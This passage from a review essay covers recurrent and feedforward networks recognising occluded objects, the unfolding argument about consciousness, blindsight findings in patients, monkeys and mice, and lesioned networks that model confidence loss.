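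Accuracy was only weakly related to the number of weights. It was much more closely related to computational depth, and levelled off at a depth of about eight. Kang and colleagues also built a version of the large feedforward network in which some layers shared weights, as the steps of a recurrent network do. It did slightly worse than the version without sharing, so repeating the same computation seems to bring no benefit in itself.

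The recurrent networks give cleaner evidence for the role of depth, because the researchers could add steps and change nothing else. The large feedforward network was wider as well as deeper, so its success does not isolate the effect of depth. Recurrence still had one clear advantage, since recurrent networks did far better than feedforward networks with the same number of weights. This fits the results with digits, where every network had few weights and the recurrent ones used theirs several times. It also explains why Rajaei and colleagues could find a large advantage for a recurrent network that amounted to 152 layers.

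### Explaining away the object in front

The deep feedforward network was about as accurate, but the recurrent networks seemed to reach their answers differently. They used information they had already extracted about the front object to interpret the visible part of the one behind it. This is explaining-away, in which finding one cause for an odd observation leaves less reason to look for another.

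Suppose the hidden item is equally likely to be a T-shirt or a pullover, and no long sleeve is visible. A T-shirt never shows a long sleeve, and an uncovered pullover fails to show one only 10% of the time, for example because it is folded. On this evidence alone, the probability of a T-shirt is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. But if a bag covers the place where the sleeve would be, neither item could show one, so the probability goes back to 50%. Recognising the bag removes a misleading reason to answer "T-shirt", and the network can decide on other features.

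Kang and colleagues looked for this by changing what the networks had to name. Almost all the recurrent networks recognised the hidden object better when they had to name the front object first than when they had to name only the hidden one. Feedforward networks that named both at once recognised the hidden object slightly worse than those that named only that object. Naming the hidden object first did not improve recognition of the front object, which was in full view, so the benefit did not come simply from learning to name two objects.

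Recurrent networks that identified the front object first recognised the hidden one better than networks that used the opposite order, although both had the same number of steps to identify it. The researchers found the same effect in CORnet-R, another recurrent version of CORnet, using realistic images of objects in rooms. The gap shrank as CORnet-R ran for longer, but it did not close.

The researchers then replaced the basic recurrent network's state after the first step with that of an identical network shown a different front object with the same hidden object behind it. The network became much worse at identifying the hidden object, but still identified the front one as well as before. The effect was largest when they replaced the state of the early layers. Because the picture itself had not changed, this is good evidence that the network carried information about the front object forward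 in time and used it.

Explaining-away did not require recurrence either. The researchers built feedforward networks that named the front object from an intermediate layer and the hidden object from a later one. These recognised the hidden object better than networks of the same depth that named the objects in the reverse order. Explaining-away had distinguished the recurrent networks from the original feedforward ones because only the recurrent ones had named the objects in sequence.

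Ernst, Triesch and Burwick (2019) had earlier found hints of the same process in *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders*. They tracked a recurrent network's activity while it processed images of digits partly hidden by other digits. Over four steps, the activity moved closer to the pattern for the hidden digit alone, relative to the patterns for the digits in front. After training, the recurrent weights also summed to slightly less than zero, as one might expect if they partly subtract the effect of the digits in front.

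Kang and colleagues built a network that redraws the hidden object. It receives a picture of the overlapping objects and a separate picture of the front one, then revises its guess over five steps. A classifier trained only on uncovered objects recognised the redrawn objects almost as well as a classifier trained on covered objects recognised the hidden objects in the original pictures. The method worked much worse when the hidden object could also be rotated and shifted, which suggests that restoring an object's appearance is harder than naming it.

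### Do people do it too?

The researchers showed participants one object on its own for half a second, then, after 25 or 50 milliseconds, a picture of two overlapping objects for 400 milliseconds. The first object was either the one that would appear in front or a random one. Participants then chose which of two objects had been at the back. The researchers used this design because people told to ignore the front object might recognise it anyway.

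Participants were right 76.5% of the time after seeing the front object and 72.5% after seeing a random one. They answered about 40 milliseconds faster after the front object. The advantage held at low, medium and high levels of covering. Kang and colleagues argue that ordinary priming would not produce it, because priming should favour the object participants had just seen, which was the wrong answer.

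A random first object may also hurt performance, though, because it gives participants a third object to keep apart from the other two. The experiment had no condition without a preview, so it can't show whether the front object helped or the random one interfered. The experiment took place online, and only 41 of the 182 people who started it passed the checks on attention, speed and accuracy. The result supports explaining-away in people, but it doesn't show that they use recurrent connections for it, because the experiment had no mask and no recording of brain activity.

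### The unfolding argument

These experiments leave open whether some other task might be too hard for any feedforward network. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Unfolding Argument* that there can be no such task, and draw a conclusion about consciousness from this. They use "unfolding" to mean replacing a recurrent network with a feedforward one that has the same inputs and outputs.

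They argue against what they call causal structure theories, which tie consciousness to how a system's parts act on one another. They include recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory, in which a quantity called phi is calculated from a system's causal structure and is zero for anything purely feedforward. They conclude that such a theory is false if it allows an unfolded network to be conscious, and beyond scientific testing if it implies that the unfolded network is unconscious, because no experiment on consciousness could distinguish that network from the recurrent original. Critics have attacked all four of the argument's premises.

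#### Evidence about consciousness rests on reports

The argument starts from the premise that science relies on physical measurements, which in consciousness research rest on what people report. In a masking trial, the reports are a key press and a visibility rating. Doerig and colleagues hold that even experiments that stimulate the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses fit this description, because the stimulation is just another input.

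Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, object that this approach is behaviourist. According to the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they also consider the original paper functionalist, and would instead build theories on conscious experience itself. The objection has some force. If an alert person looks straight at a large, unmasked picture, most of us would assume, without waiting for a report, that the person sees it, because we know what we would see in the same position.

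In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that integrated information theory separates experience from everything measurable. If two systems can give the same reports while only one has experience, then experience doesn't influence what they report, and we can't trust reports about it. But the theory starts from such reports, so accepting it would undermine the reasons for believing it.

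This is less damaging to Lamme. He identifies consciousness with a physical process, and in people that process presumably helps to produce the report. So human reports could be good evidence of human experience even if a machine could give identical reports without having any. A fuel gauge is likewise good evidence of fuel, even though someone could build a dial that moves the same way with no tank attached. But Lamme can't use the machine's reports to show that it has no experience.

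#### A feedforward system can behave like a recurrent one

The mathematical premise is that every recurrent system has feedforward equivalents with the same input-output behaviour, and vice versa. Unrolling a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps gives an exact feedforward equivalent. Doerig and colleagues rely on a more general theorem, that a feedforward network with enough units can approximate any input-output function as closely as desired.

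Conversely, they show that one can insert a recurrent part into a feedforward network without changing its behaviour, by adding further layers that exactly cancel the part's effect. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, just as it can't show that recurrence is necessary.

The obvious objection is that no skull could hold an unrolled human brain. If one step stood for 10 milliseconds, unrolling one second of activity would take 100 copies of every unit, and a longer task would need more. Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward networks usually need many more neurons and that nobody will probably ever see an unrolled cortex. They think this explains why brains are recurrent, but see no reason why a limit on space and energy should also determine what is conscious.

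They also give a smaller example, in which a surgeon replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that produces the same outgoing impulses from the same incoming ones. The rest of the brain would work as before, and the patient would still talk about enjoying the sound of rain. A causal structure theorist would have to say that the patient may no longer hear anything consciously, even though nothing the patient says or does has changed. Even this smaller replacement would raise the problem for a masking trial, which lasts only about a second.

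A better objection is that a recurrent network and its unrolled version do not generally respond in the same way to the same damage, even though they behave identically while intact. Destroying one unit of the recurrent network removes it at every step, whereas the unrolled version has a separate copy of that unit for each step. To get the same effect, an experimenter would have to destroy every copy, which requires knowing how the network is wired. This difference matters for any experiment that damages a network, but it shows only that the two are built differently, which nobody disputes.

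#### Identical behaviour leaves nothing to tell the systems apart

The next premise is that no experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output behaviour, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings. According to SelfAwarePatterns, Tsuchiya and colleagues in effect add "except for consciousness" to this premise. They also think it fair to consider what we know about the inside of a human head when comparing a person with a black box that behaves like one.

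The added words restate the disagreement but don't help settle it. Comparing the robot with people is more helpful. Each of us knows at first hand that we are conscious, and other people resemble us in both brain structure and behaviour. A feedforward robot would resemble us only in behaviour, so we have less reason to think it is conscious. But it would differ from us in many ways, and this reasoning doesn't show that the lack of recurrent loops is the difference that matters.

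Another objection is that the argument would rule out too many theories. For an experiment with 1,200 photographs, each shown at three SOAs and once without a mask, a table with 4,800 entries could list the usual human answer and visibility rating for every trial. The table would match people perfectly on that experiment without seeing anything in any sense. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a robot that runs entirely on a much larger table of this kind. If matching behaviour rules out theories about wiring, it should also rule out theories about how the mind processes information, such as global workspace theory, because the table does not process information as a person does.

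Kleiner made this point mathematically, showing that the premises count against almost all theories of consciousness. He and Hoel then developed it into the more general "substitution argument". *C-Wars* (Ganesh, 2020) replies to that argument in defence of the original. Herzog and colleagues answer that if a global workspace is defined by its function, a lookup table that does the same job also has one. This saves the theory but leaves "workspace" meaning little more than behaving in a certain way. A workspace is supposed to make one piece of information available to many processes at once, and a table that goes straight from question to answer has no such processes.

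Doerig and colleagues describe a feedforward workspace in which each layer copies its contents to the next, while other networks read from the layers as needed. This design makes information widely available without loops. It supports their claim that some functions survive unfolding, but doesn't commit them to saying that every lookup table has those functions.

#### Brain activity cannot serve as the test

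The last premise is that researchers cannot assume in advance that a measure of brain activity is a sign of consciousness, because they are trying to find out how brain activity and consciousness are related. Anyone who said that a network must be unconscious because it has no recurrent activity would be assuming that recurrent processing theory is true, which still has to be shown.

Kleiner considers this premise unwarranted and shows that the argument fails without it. Researchers can use brain activity as evidence without deciding beforehand what it means. For example, they can use a magnetic pulse to disrupt feedback just as it arrives in V1 and ask people what they saw. If people saw the picture as clearly as before, the result would count against Lamme. The experiment is not circular, because researchers don't have to assume that he is right to run it.

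The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Doerig and colleagues accept that causal structure may be a good marker of consciousness in people, because a brain of limited size happens to need that structure for the processing that accompanies consciousness. But they deny that recurrence is the same thing as consciousness. A pulse that removes both feedback and visibility fits either view, because it shows what a human brain needs in order to see but not whether a system built differently would need it too.

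### What this means for recurrent processing theory

If a recurrent network reproduced human accuracy, errors and visibility ratings at every SOA, an unrolled, feedforward copy would reproduce them equally well. The match would therefore not be evidence that consciousness requires recurrence. A perfect match by a feedforward network would not refute Lamme either, since he could say that the network gives the right answers unconsciously. He could say the same of a feedforward network that imitates blindsight.

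A failure to match people is no more informative about consciousness than a match is. When a shallow feedforward network does worse than people on covered objects, the most likely explanation, given the comparison of 23 architectures, is that it has too few layers. Adding layers may fix this, but nobody would conclude that they had made the network conscious.

How much this matters depends on the version of recurrent processing theory. The paper by Mudrik and colleagues describes a functionalist reading, under which an unrolled network that groups features into objects as the brain does would meet the theory's requirement, and the unfolding argument does not apply. This reading makes the theory easier to test in machines, but recurrence is no longer essential to it. If Lamme instead holds to his 2006 suggestion of defining consciousness as recurrent processing, recurrence remains essential,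 and no behavioural match can be evidence for or against his view.

Networks can still help establish how the human brain recognises things. The brain has limited space, and recurrent networks do more with fewer weights, so a task that requires great computational depth gives some reason to expect recurrence in the brain. Recordings from the brain can then test this. The choice of pictures matters, because Kang and colleagues found that networks trained with and without covered objects respond almost identically to uncovered objects and differ clearly only on covered ones. A network may therefore respond like the visual cortex to ordinary photographs but process covered objects quite differently.

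Explaining-away also suggests an experiment with masks. If people need time to recognise the front object before they can make sense of the hidden one, showing them the front object beforehand should let them recognise the hidden one at a shorter SOA. Experimenters could also collect visibility ratings and compare trials with equal accuracy to see whether the preview makes the hidden object look clearer or only easier to guess.

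## What blindsight patients can and cannot do

A stroke or head injury can destroy V1 permanently, whereas a mask disturbs it for only a fraction of a second. Most of what researchers know about human vision without V1 comes from a few patients, especially two men known as DB and GY.

The patient DB had lost V1 in his right hemisphere and said he saw nothing in the left half of his visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the first experiments on him, in which Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed a light in the blind half and asked DB to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but when he pointed with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger stimuli. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from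 a vertical one, well above chance.

GY was eight when a traffic accident destroyed nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere, sparing a small part that serves the centre of gaze. As a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Phillips (2021) reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that, in his blind right field, GY can still distinguish emotional expressions on faces, choose which of two intervals contained a flashing black disc, and judge the direction of a moving stimulus, in some conditions almost without error.

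Blindsight patients can sometimes detect a stimulus better in the blind field than in the sighted field. Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*, found that the patient DB could detect a stimulus of 8% contrast in his blind field but needed 12% in his sighted field. His sighted field was no worse than that of six people of his age, so a weak sighted field does not explain his blind field's advantage for this stimulus.

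Many patients do not show blindsight. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* reports on twelve people who scored between 44% and 55% on four two-choice tasks, no better than guessing. Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026) say in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* that about 60% of patients who have lost conscious vision through damage to V1 have blindsight.

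### Routes around V1

Some cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the thalamic relay between the eye and V1, bypass V1 and connect directly to later visual areas, notably the motion area MT. Another route runs from the retina to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, then through the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus, to visual areas beyond V1.

*The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) reviews attempts to match these routes to patients' abilities. Pointing and eye movements seem to depend on the colliculus and its connections to the parietal lobe. Patients who can direct attention to things in the blind field probably rely on MT. Those whose abilities appear only in forced-choice tests may rely on connections from the LGN to areas that identify objects.

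Researchers disagree about how much each route contributes. Among 17 patients with V1 damage, all those with blindsight had an intact connection between the LGN and MT, and *Blindsight relies on a functional connection* attributes the ability to this connection and not to the pulvinar. However, inhibiting the pulvinar in two macaques worsened their blindsight performance. *The Superior Colliculus and Amygdala Support Evaluation of Face Trait in Blindsight* links judgements about faces to other structures. The experiments used different stimuli and tasks, so each conclusion may hold for the ability tested.

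The surviving routes may also need time to take over. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) removed V1 on one side in two macaques. Just after the operation, the monkeys did barely better than chance at looking towards a target on the affected side. About eight weeks later they were right more than 90% of the time. GY had decades to adapt, and brain scans suggest that some of his connections to MT have grown stronger.

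Lamme has cited blindsight as substantial evidence that awareness depends on feedback to V1. Destroying V1 prevents that feedback, but it also removes the main forward input to later areas and causes cells in the LGN to die. Bhatla and colleagues found that patients' LGN had shrunk by an average of 34% on the damaged side. A lesion is therefore no better than a mask at removing feedback alone.

### Equal accuracy, unequal seeing

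Patients usually see much better in their intact field. To compare the two fields at equal accuracy, Persaud and colleagues (2011) lowered the contrast in GY's intact field until he did about equally well in both. His task was to judge whether a grating with vertical stripes was above or below one with horizontal stripes. Thorat and Chopra describe the experiment in detail.

| | Normal field | Blind field |
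|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 79% |
| Trials on which GY reported seeing the stimuli | 43% | 3% |
| Trials on which GY bet on his answer | 66% | 69% |
| Correlation between betting and being right | 0.52 | 0.30 |

In the betting trials, GY could stake money on his answer or take a 50:50 coin flip instead. He bet about equally often in his blind and sighted fields, so he evidently knew that his blind-field answers were good overall. But he was worse at telling which individual answers were correct in the blind field than in the sighted one.

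If the correlations are across single trials, GY would have bet on roughly 80% of his correct answers and 22% of his wrong ones in the normal field, and on roughly 76% and 42% in the blind field. These rates correspond to a type-2 AUROC of about 0.79 in the normal field and 0.67 in the blind field, where chance is 0.5. His metacognitive sensitivity was therefore lower in the blind field but still above chance.

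GY still bet better in his normal field when the comparison was restricted by contrast, even though he was more accurate in the blind field (0.45 against 0.25). Greater accuracy therefore can't explain his better bets. But GY is only one patient, and Michel and Lau note in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that he also has a small lesion of unknown importance in the right parietal cortex.

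GY also had trouble responding opposite a stimulus he could not see. In a 2008 experiment by Persaud and Cowey, he had to name the location opposite a grating. He managed this in his normal field, but in his blind field he tended to name the grating's actual location, and did so more often as its contrast rose. This resembles the failure of masked participants to respond opposite an unseen cue. Thorat and Chopra don't count it as evidence about awareness, because when GY only had to name the grating's actual location, he was right 95% of the time in his normal field but 64% in his blind field.

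### How caution can imitate blindness

GY reported seeing something on 3% of trials, but on the other 97% he may have had a faint impression that he didn't think worth calling "seeing". Critics have made this argument since the early 1980s, and signal detection theory shows how much it can explain.

Suppose the observer's evidence that a target is present varies from trial to trial along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve centres on 0 for a blank and on 1 for a target, so d′ is 1. When asked "Did you see it?", the observer says yes only if the evidence exceeds a criterion. A cautious observer might set the criterion at 2, and would then say yes on only 16% of target trials and about 2% of blank ones.

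Now give the same observer two intervals, one with a target and one without, and ask which contained the target. The observer can pick the interval with more evidence and needs no criterion. The difference in evidence between the two intervals averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, because both intervals vary. The chance of a correct choice is therefore

Φ(1/√2) ≈ 76%

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. With a criterion of 3, the observer would say "seen" on only about 2% of target trials and still choose correctly 76% of the time. An observer with perfectly ordinary weak vision can thus look like a blindsight patient, if the only evidence is that "seen" is rare and forced choices are good.

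### The gap between detecting and choosing

However, caution does not affect d′. If caution were the only explanation, a patient's yes/no answers and forced choices should give the same d′ after correcting for the factor of √2 that comes from comparing two intervals.

Azzopardi and Cowey tested this with GY in 1997. They estimated his sensitivity across a range of criteria, because a single hit rate and false-alarm rate can give a misleading d′ if evidence varies more on target trials than on blank ones. In his intact field, the two tasks agreed as the theory predicts. For static stimuli in his blind field, his sensitivity was significantly higher in forced choice than in yes/no detection. People with normal vision showed no such gap.

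The following year, Azzopardi and Cowey's *Blindsight and visual awareness* compared static with moving targets. GY's criterion differed significantly between the two kinds of task, so caution explains some of his denials. But according to Michel and Lau, the gap in sensitivity between the tasks disappeared when the targets moved.

Yoshida and Isa found the same gap in their monkeys. In the forced-choice task, a target appeared at one of two positions and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes/no task, some trials had no target, and on those the monkey had to keep its eyes still. For comparison, the researchers showed faint targets on the unaffected side.

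| | Correct in forced choice | Targets found in yes/no task: expected | Targets found in yes/no task: actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected side, monkey T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Affected side, monkey A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Faint target on normal side, monkey T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Faint target on normal side, monkey A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The expected figures assume that a monkey either locates the target or guesses, and that half of its guesses are right. For example, a monkey that locates 87.6% of targets and guesses on the other 12.4% would be right 93.8% of the time. The gap also appeared when Yoshida and Isa varied how often targets occurred and estimated sensitivity without this crude assumption.

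The monkeys leaned towards "yes" on the affected side, whereas GY leans towards "no". An unwillingness to say "yes" therefore can't be what produces the gap in both species. An unstable criterion might. If the criterion wanders from trial to trial with a standard deviation of j, the measured yes/no sensitivity falls to

d′ / √(1 + j²)

With a true d′ of 1 and j equal to 1, an experimenter would measure a d′ of only 0.71. Forced-choice results would be unaffected, since the task needs no criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested this explanation for GY. It leaves open why his criterion would vary for static targets in the blind field but not for moving ones.

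### A patient who could grade what she saw

Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, suspected that the problem was asking patients for a plain yes or no. Their patient, GR, was a 31-year-old woman left blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field by a brain haemorrhage. A triangle, circle or square appeared for between 60 milliseconds and one second, followed by a mask. GR then named the shape and said whether she had seen it.

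In the blind quarter of her visual field, the patient reported seeing 7 of 33 shapes and named 6 of those correctly. She also correctly named 12 of the 26 she did not report seeing. The link between reporting a shape as seen and naming it correctly was not significant in this quarter, but it was very strong in the matching quarter on her good side.

After GR had practised with the four-point perceptual awareness scale, the researchers repeated the experiment using it. This time her ratings tracked her accuracy as well in the blind quarter as in the intact one. When they counted only "clear image" as seen, the results looked almost exactly like her earlier yes/no answers. When they also counted "almost clear image", her awareness tracked her accuracy. Overgaard and colleagues conclude that GR had degraded conscious vision and had been setting her threshold for "seen" too high.

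The result is a good reason to distrust yes/no reports, but it is weak evidence for reinterpreting blindsight in general. GR hardly showed blindsight, since someone guessing among three shapes would get 12 or more of 26 right about one time in eight. The scale also defines "almost clear image" as thinking one knows what the shape was, which is close to a confidence rating, so some link with accuracy is built in. GY's bets also measured confidence, yet they did not track his accuracy equally well in both fields. The two patients may have different kinds of residual vision.

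### Degraded or unconscious?

Phillips extends the argument to blindsight as a whole. He holds that patients consciously see things in the blind field, but that the experience is so poor and so unlike normal sight that they don't acknowledge it. He points to an experiment by Stoerig and Barth, in which GY's visual field appeared almost complete when they asked whether he was "aware" of a light rather than whether he "saw" it. Phillips attributes the detection gap to an unstable criterion, which he thinks patients find hard to steady because they have little experience of static stimuli in the blind field.

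Michel and Lau accept that patients are sometimes aware of something, especially if it moves fast and has high contrast. They deny that this awareness explains the patients' abilities, because a patient can know that something has appeared without knowing whether its stripes are vertical. They suggest that patients may learn to notice side effects of the stimulus, such as their own eye movements. They also point out that a patient Phillips uses as evidence reported awareness on more than half of the trials but performed at chance in four of five tasks.

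Derrien and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call "blindsense", in which patients can tell when something is in the blind field but insist that the feeling is not visual and fail forced-choice tests. It occurred in half of one group of patients, though other researchers dispute it. If it is real, a vague awareness and the ability to discriminate can each occur without the other.

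Michel and Lau argue that the caution explanation would require GY to apply very different standards to his two visual fields within one experiment, while betting equally often in both. Healthy observers are not good at using different criteria for different locations. Phillips can answer that the two fields give GY different kinds of experience, so he would naturally judge them differently. Phillips could explain GY's poor bets the same way, since strange experiences may be hard to evaluate. Michel and Lau reply that GY had years of practice in such experiments and still could not judge his blind-field answers trial by trial.

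The deeper disagreement is over what a criterion is. Michel and Lau distinguish a response criterion, which determines when someone says "yes", from a perceptual criterion, which determines when activity in the visual system becomes an experience. For example, neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is there, but people don't see a faint elephant as a result. On this view, V1 damage could leave GY with signals that guide his choices but fall below the perceptual criterion. His response criterion would then be unstable because he has no experience to base it on.

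We cannot tell from GY's answers which of these accounts is right. When experimenters told him to guess whenever he was unsure that a target was present, his bias towards "no" disappeared. Phillips would expect this if GY had been too cautious about reporting a faint experience, but Michel and Lau would expect it too, because instructions can change what people say without changing what they see. The two sides agree on most of the behaviour, so a simulation can aim to match it before anyone has settled whether GY's blind-field vision is unconscious.

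### Blindsight-like behaviour in mice

Bhatla and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual scene towards large black-and-white targets. The mouse had to run to the left or right target if one appeared together with a central target, and to the central target if it appeared alone. Running to the centre therefore amounted to reporting that there was no target at the side.

After the researchers removed V1 on the left, the mice mostly ran to the centre even when there was also a target on the right. But when the right-hand target appeared alone, they ran towards it more often than they ran right on blank trials. By the researchers' criteria, 14 of 16 mice were blind on the right, and 8 of those 14 showed blindsight-like behaviour.

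The mice without V1 may have favoured the central target just because the one on the right had become less conspicuous to them. To check, Bhatla and colleagues dimmed the right-hand target for intact mice until they ignored it in favour of the central one. Unlike the mice without V1, these mice also failed to find the dimmed target when it appeared alone. The researchers concede that other ways of making the target less conspicuous might reproduce the effect. The two conditions also used different displays, so the evidence for a detection gap is weaker than in the monkeys, which saw the same targets in both tasks.

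More surprisingly, the results depended heavily on the method of damage. Removing V1 by suction also killed many cells in the LGN. A toxin that destroyed V1 but largely spared the LGN barely affected the mice's vision when they were tested one or ten days later. A drug that silenced V1 left them with no sight on the affected side after two hours, not even blindsight. Silencing the hippocampus, a structure better known for memory, produced blindsight-like behaviour.

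Bhatla and colleagues infer that the hippocampus supports conscious vision. People with hippocampal damage don't report losing their sight, which the researchers attribute to compensation by other areas. *Vision shapes neural maps of space through an ancient midbrain pathway* (Brenner, Ruediger and colleagues, 2026) at least shows that visual signals can reach the mouse hippocampus through the superior colliculus, without V1. Testing an artificial network immediately after damaging it is more like silencing V1 with a drug than like testing GY decades after his accident.

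### Four signatures to reproduce

The behaviour that a damaged network would have to match, with an undamaged part of the same network as its comparison, comes down to four findings:

- Spared discrimination: forced choices about stimuli in the affected region are well above chance.
- Absent reports of seeing: "seen" is rare or missing there, even when accuracy equals that of the intact region.
- Weak metacognitive sensitivity: at equal accuracy, confidence separates right from wrong answers less well than in the intact region, though in GY it still did so to some extent.
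- A detection gap: sensitivity to the same static stimuli is lower in yes/no detection than in forced choice, and faint stimuli in the intact region do not produce this difference.

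## Networks damaged to imitate blindsight

Researchers lesion a trained network by removing, zeroing or weakening part of it to see which abilities survive. They can damage a network more precisely than a stroke damages a brain, by silencing one layer without changing any other weights, and can then undo the damage and show the network the same pictures again. To imitate blindsight, they look for damage that leaves most of the network's answers correct but impairs something else, usually its confidence.

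When damage to a network harms one ability and spares another (a dissociation), the value of the result depends on whether the network's design made it unavoidable. A dissociation is wired in if the diagram of connections is enough to predict it, just as a house's wiring plan is enough to predict that removing the fuse for the lights will leave the sockets working. It is emergent if it depends on what the network has learned, so that the same damage to the same design could have had a different effect. A wired-in dissociation mainly confirms that the designer connected the parts as intended, whereas an emergent one can surprise the designer and is therefore better evidence about why brain damage might have the same effect.

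### Recognising a face without naming it

The earliest of these simulations is about face recognition rather than blindsight. People with prosopagnosia can see a face but can't tell whose it is. Some still show covert recognition, meaning that indirect tests reveal knowledge they can't report. For example, they may learn to pair a famous face with its real name faster than with someone else's.

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, proposed that these patients' system for recognising faces is damaged but not destroyed, and that indirect tests can detect what is left. They were challenging the interpretation that the system is intact but has lost contact with other systems in the brain.

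Their network had groups of units for faces, names and general knowledge about people, such as their occupations. Connections ran in both directions through hidden units, which are neither inputs nor outputs. Training adjusted the weights until a person's face could retrieve their name and occupation. Farah and colleagues then lesioned the visual part of the network. It could no longer name faces reliably, but it showed covert recognition in three different tasks. It relearned correct pairings of faces and names faster than incorrect ones, its activity settled faster for familiar faces, and presenting a face affected how it classified a name by occupation.

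As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose the network produces a name once the name's units receive an input of 1. The face supplies 1.2 before the damage but only 0.4 afterwards, so naming fails. If each round of retraining adds 0.1, the correct name needs 6 more rounds, while a wrong name starts from 0 and needs 10. The 0.4 also gives the correct name a head start when the written name appears. The network can therefore fail the naming test and pass the others because the signal is weak, even though recognition is still connected to the rest of the network.

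In *Understanding covert recognition*, Burton, Young and colleagues obtained a similar pattern from a different kind of damage. They modelled the patient PH, who could not overtly recognise people he knew but performed normally on indirect tests. Their network implemented an existing theory of face recognition, and they changed only the connections that link recognising a face to identifying the person. The network then behaved much as PH did in tests of priming and interference.

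This result is closer to being built into the network's design, because the researchers weakened a link between two stages that their theory had already separated. In the network that Farah and colleagues damaged, naming and the indirect tests relied on many of the same units, and the network's diagram did not show which would fail first. But since both kinds of damage can produce covert recognition, a patient's success on indirect tests doesn't show whether the face system is damaged or disconnected.

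The face network is a limited model of blindsight, because people with prosopagnosia can see faces but not recognize them, and the simulation had no measure of confidence. Its main lesson for blindsight is that a weak signal can look like an intact but unconscious system, which fits Phillips's view that blindsight patients have degraded vision. But a weak signal alone doesn't explain the detection gap, because faint stimuli in the intact field don't produce one.

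### A second network that bets on the first

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, added the measure that the face network lacked. They proposed that people's bets on their own answers depend on learned representations of their own internal states. To test this, they trained networks to bet on their own responses, and reported a good fit to human data.

Pasquali and Cleeremans later worked with Vargas, Kastel and colleagues on a new version of the task, described in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). As in the original, the first network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller layer. A comparator then subtracts the output from the input, unit by unit. The second network uses these differences to activate one of two wagering units, for either a high or a low bet.

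The network's inputs are lists of 100 numbers rather than pictures. Half of them contain only faint noise, with every value between 0 and 0.02. In the other half, one value, representing the stimulus, can be much higher, up to 1. To imitate blindsight, the researchers raise the background noise slightly after training rather than lesioning the network. To imitate ordinary poor vision, they make the stimulus fainter.

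With only three units, one can see how an answer and a bet might come apart:

| | Input | Output | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 0.01, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.85, 0.00 | 0.08 |
| High noise | 0.30, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.05, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.75 |

The second output is the highest in both cases, so the network locates the stimulus correctly. But if the wagering units have learned that large differences usually mean a wrong answer, they will bet low on the noisy pattern. The network then answers correctly but bets low, as a blindsight patient might.

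This dissociation is partly built in, because the design gives betting its own units and input. But the noise affects both networks, and the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that it will impair the bets more than the answers. That depends on how the wagering units learned to use the differences.

A low bet can also mean either that the second network lacks information about whether the answer is right or that its threshold for a high bet is too strict. If it bets low on every noisy pattern, the bets no longer separate right from wrong answers. But the differences may still be smaller when the answer is right, in which case the information is present and the threshold is too strict. Caution creates the same problem in patients. Separating the two explanations requires a graded confidence rating or a threshold that the researchers adjust for each condition.

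The 2025 version doesn't show whether the network ever answered correctly but bet badly, because Vargas and colleagues report only how often the first network was right in the blindsight task. They were testing whether a second network improves learning. Across 450 training runs, accuracy averaged 95% for the basic network and 96% with the second network, a difference that was not significant. Accuracy rose to 97% when activity in the first network built up gradually over 50 steps, with or without the second network.

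### Weakening the first layer

In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) worked with images and damaged the network directly. They mainly wanted to explain why human confidence does not always follow accuracy, and blindsight was one of several cases they tried.

For this test, each network received a handwritten digit in a 32-by-32-pixel image. Signals travelled only forward through the network. Three convolutional layers and three further layers reduced the image to a list of 100 numbers. One output used this list to choose between two digits, such as 3 and 9, and another used it to estimate the probability that the choice was correct.

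The researchers trained the first output to give the correct label and the second to give 1 if the network's choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. They varied the contrast and noise of the digits, and trained 100 networks from different random starting weights.

Webb and colleagues imitated damage to V1 by multiplying all activity in the first layer by 0.01. The remaining 1% stood for signals that reach the rest of the visual system by other routes. They tested the networks at five levels of contrast without retraining them, and calculated d′ from the choices and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings.

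In undamaged networks, meta-d′ was about equal to d′, so confidence used nearly all the evidence behind the choices. In damaged networks, d′ was still high, but meta-d′ was close to zero. Confidence was much lower overall, and its distribution was almost the same for right and wrong answers. The researchers set the boundaries between confidence levels separately for each condition, so too strict a threshold for the damaged networks can't explain the loss. Meta-d′ was slightly negative in places, which they attribute to confidence distributions that don't fit the measure's assumptions. They conclude that the model captures the main metacognitive features of blindsight.

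#### How the choice could survive without the confidence

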